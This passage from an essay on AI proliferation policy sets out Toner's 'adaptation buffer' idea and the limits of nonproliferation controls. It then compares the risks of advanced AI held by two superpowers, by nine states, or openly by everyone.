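Cryptography has spread in a similar way. In 1973, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ secretly invented the encryption method now known as RSA. Three researchers at MIT invented it independently and published it in 1977, so secrecy kept it from the public for only four years. Cheap personal computers later let anyone use it.

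Toner concludes that governments can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with mines and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

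Instead, she wants governments to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a leading developer reaching an ability and that ability becoming widely available. In that time, they could stock protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and help power and water companies secure their systems. Short delays in publishing models would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

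When a developer keeps a new ability secret, defenders lose time to prepare without knowing it. If the ability takes eight months to spread and the developer hides it for six, defenders have two months left. Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders more time by disclosing the cryptographic weaknesses, but Britain's deadline for replacing the old encryption is 2030, and open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. If the ability to find these weaknesses spreads that quickly, defenders will not have enough time to replace the encryption.

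Toner acknowledges that very fast AI progress could overwhelm her approach, particularly if several threats arrived at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public much more dangerous, leaving no buffer. Still, for malicious software and biological knowledge, her proposal is more realistic than permanent nonproliferation. She thinks chip controls are more promising for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters, because a frontier developer always needs many chips. A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would probably need frontier AI, so the controls Hendrycks and colleagues propose may be most useful against such states, though they were mainly designed for other holders.

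### Two superpowers, nine states or everyone

In a world with two superpowers, each knows whom to watch. Waltz thought this made the Cold War safer than earlier periods, because neither side had to guess what a shifting group of allies would do. Inspection also needs only one agreement. But the leader tends to be furthest ahead when there are only two holders. In the illustration, there is an 84% chance that one is at least a month ahead of the other. Two superpowers are therefore a good arrangement if they can inspect each other, but a risky one if they can't. Everyone else would also live under two overwhelmingly powerful governments, each of which might be secretly developing weapons.

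When nine states have advanced AI instead of two, the top two are usually closer in capability, and more intelligence services are looking for hidden programmes. But there are also 36 pairs of possible enemies instead of one, and the victim of an anonymous attack has eight suspects. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimbala (2017) warns that a world of regional nuclear rivalries may be much harder to manage than the Cold War was. The nine would also be far from equal at first, because the United States and China lead in AI. Most of the others would depend on allied, open or stolen models, so they would do more to increase the number of potential attackers than to restrain the leaders.

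One way to make this world safer is to adapt Sagan's advice to nuclear states, which is to keep small arsenals and store warhead parts away from the missiles, under civilian control. A similar rule for AI would keep models that can design weapons separate from automated factories and military command systems, so that no small group could go from an idea to an attack by itself. Rivals would struggle to verify this, but even an unverified rule would protect a government against its own officers.

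Nine holders are better than two only if they share warnings and detect secret work quickly. If a programme can stay hidden for a year or more, the extra holders mostly add danger.

Open access would do little to help someone conquer the world, because most users lack the chips, factories and armed forces they would need, and the leading states would still have better models. It would also help honest researchers find and repair flaws. But someone who only wants to cause mass harm doesn't need to be ahead of the superpowers, so for cheap weapons the bottom row of the table applies, with far more than a hundred holders. If a million people had such access and each had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%. Many attempts would fail, and better general defences would stop more of them, but retaliation would deter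 few attackers. Open access is therefore tolerable if society can already defend against the abilities it spreads, but otherwise it is reckless.
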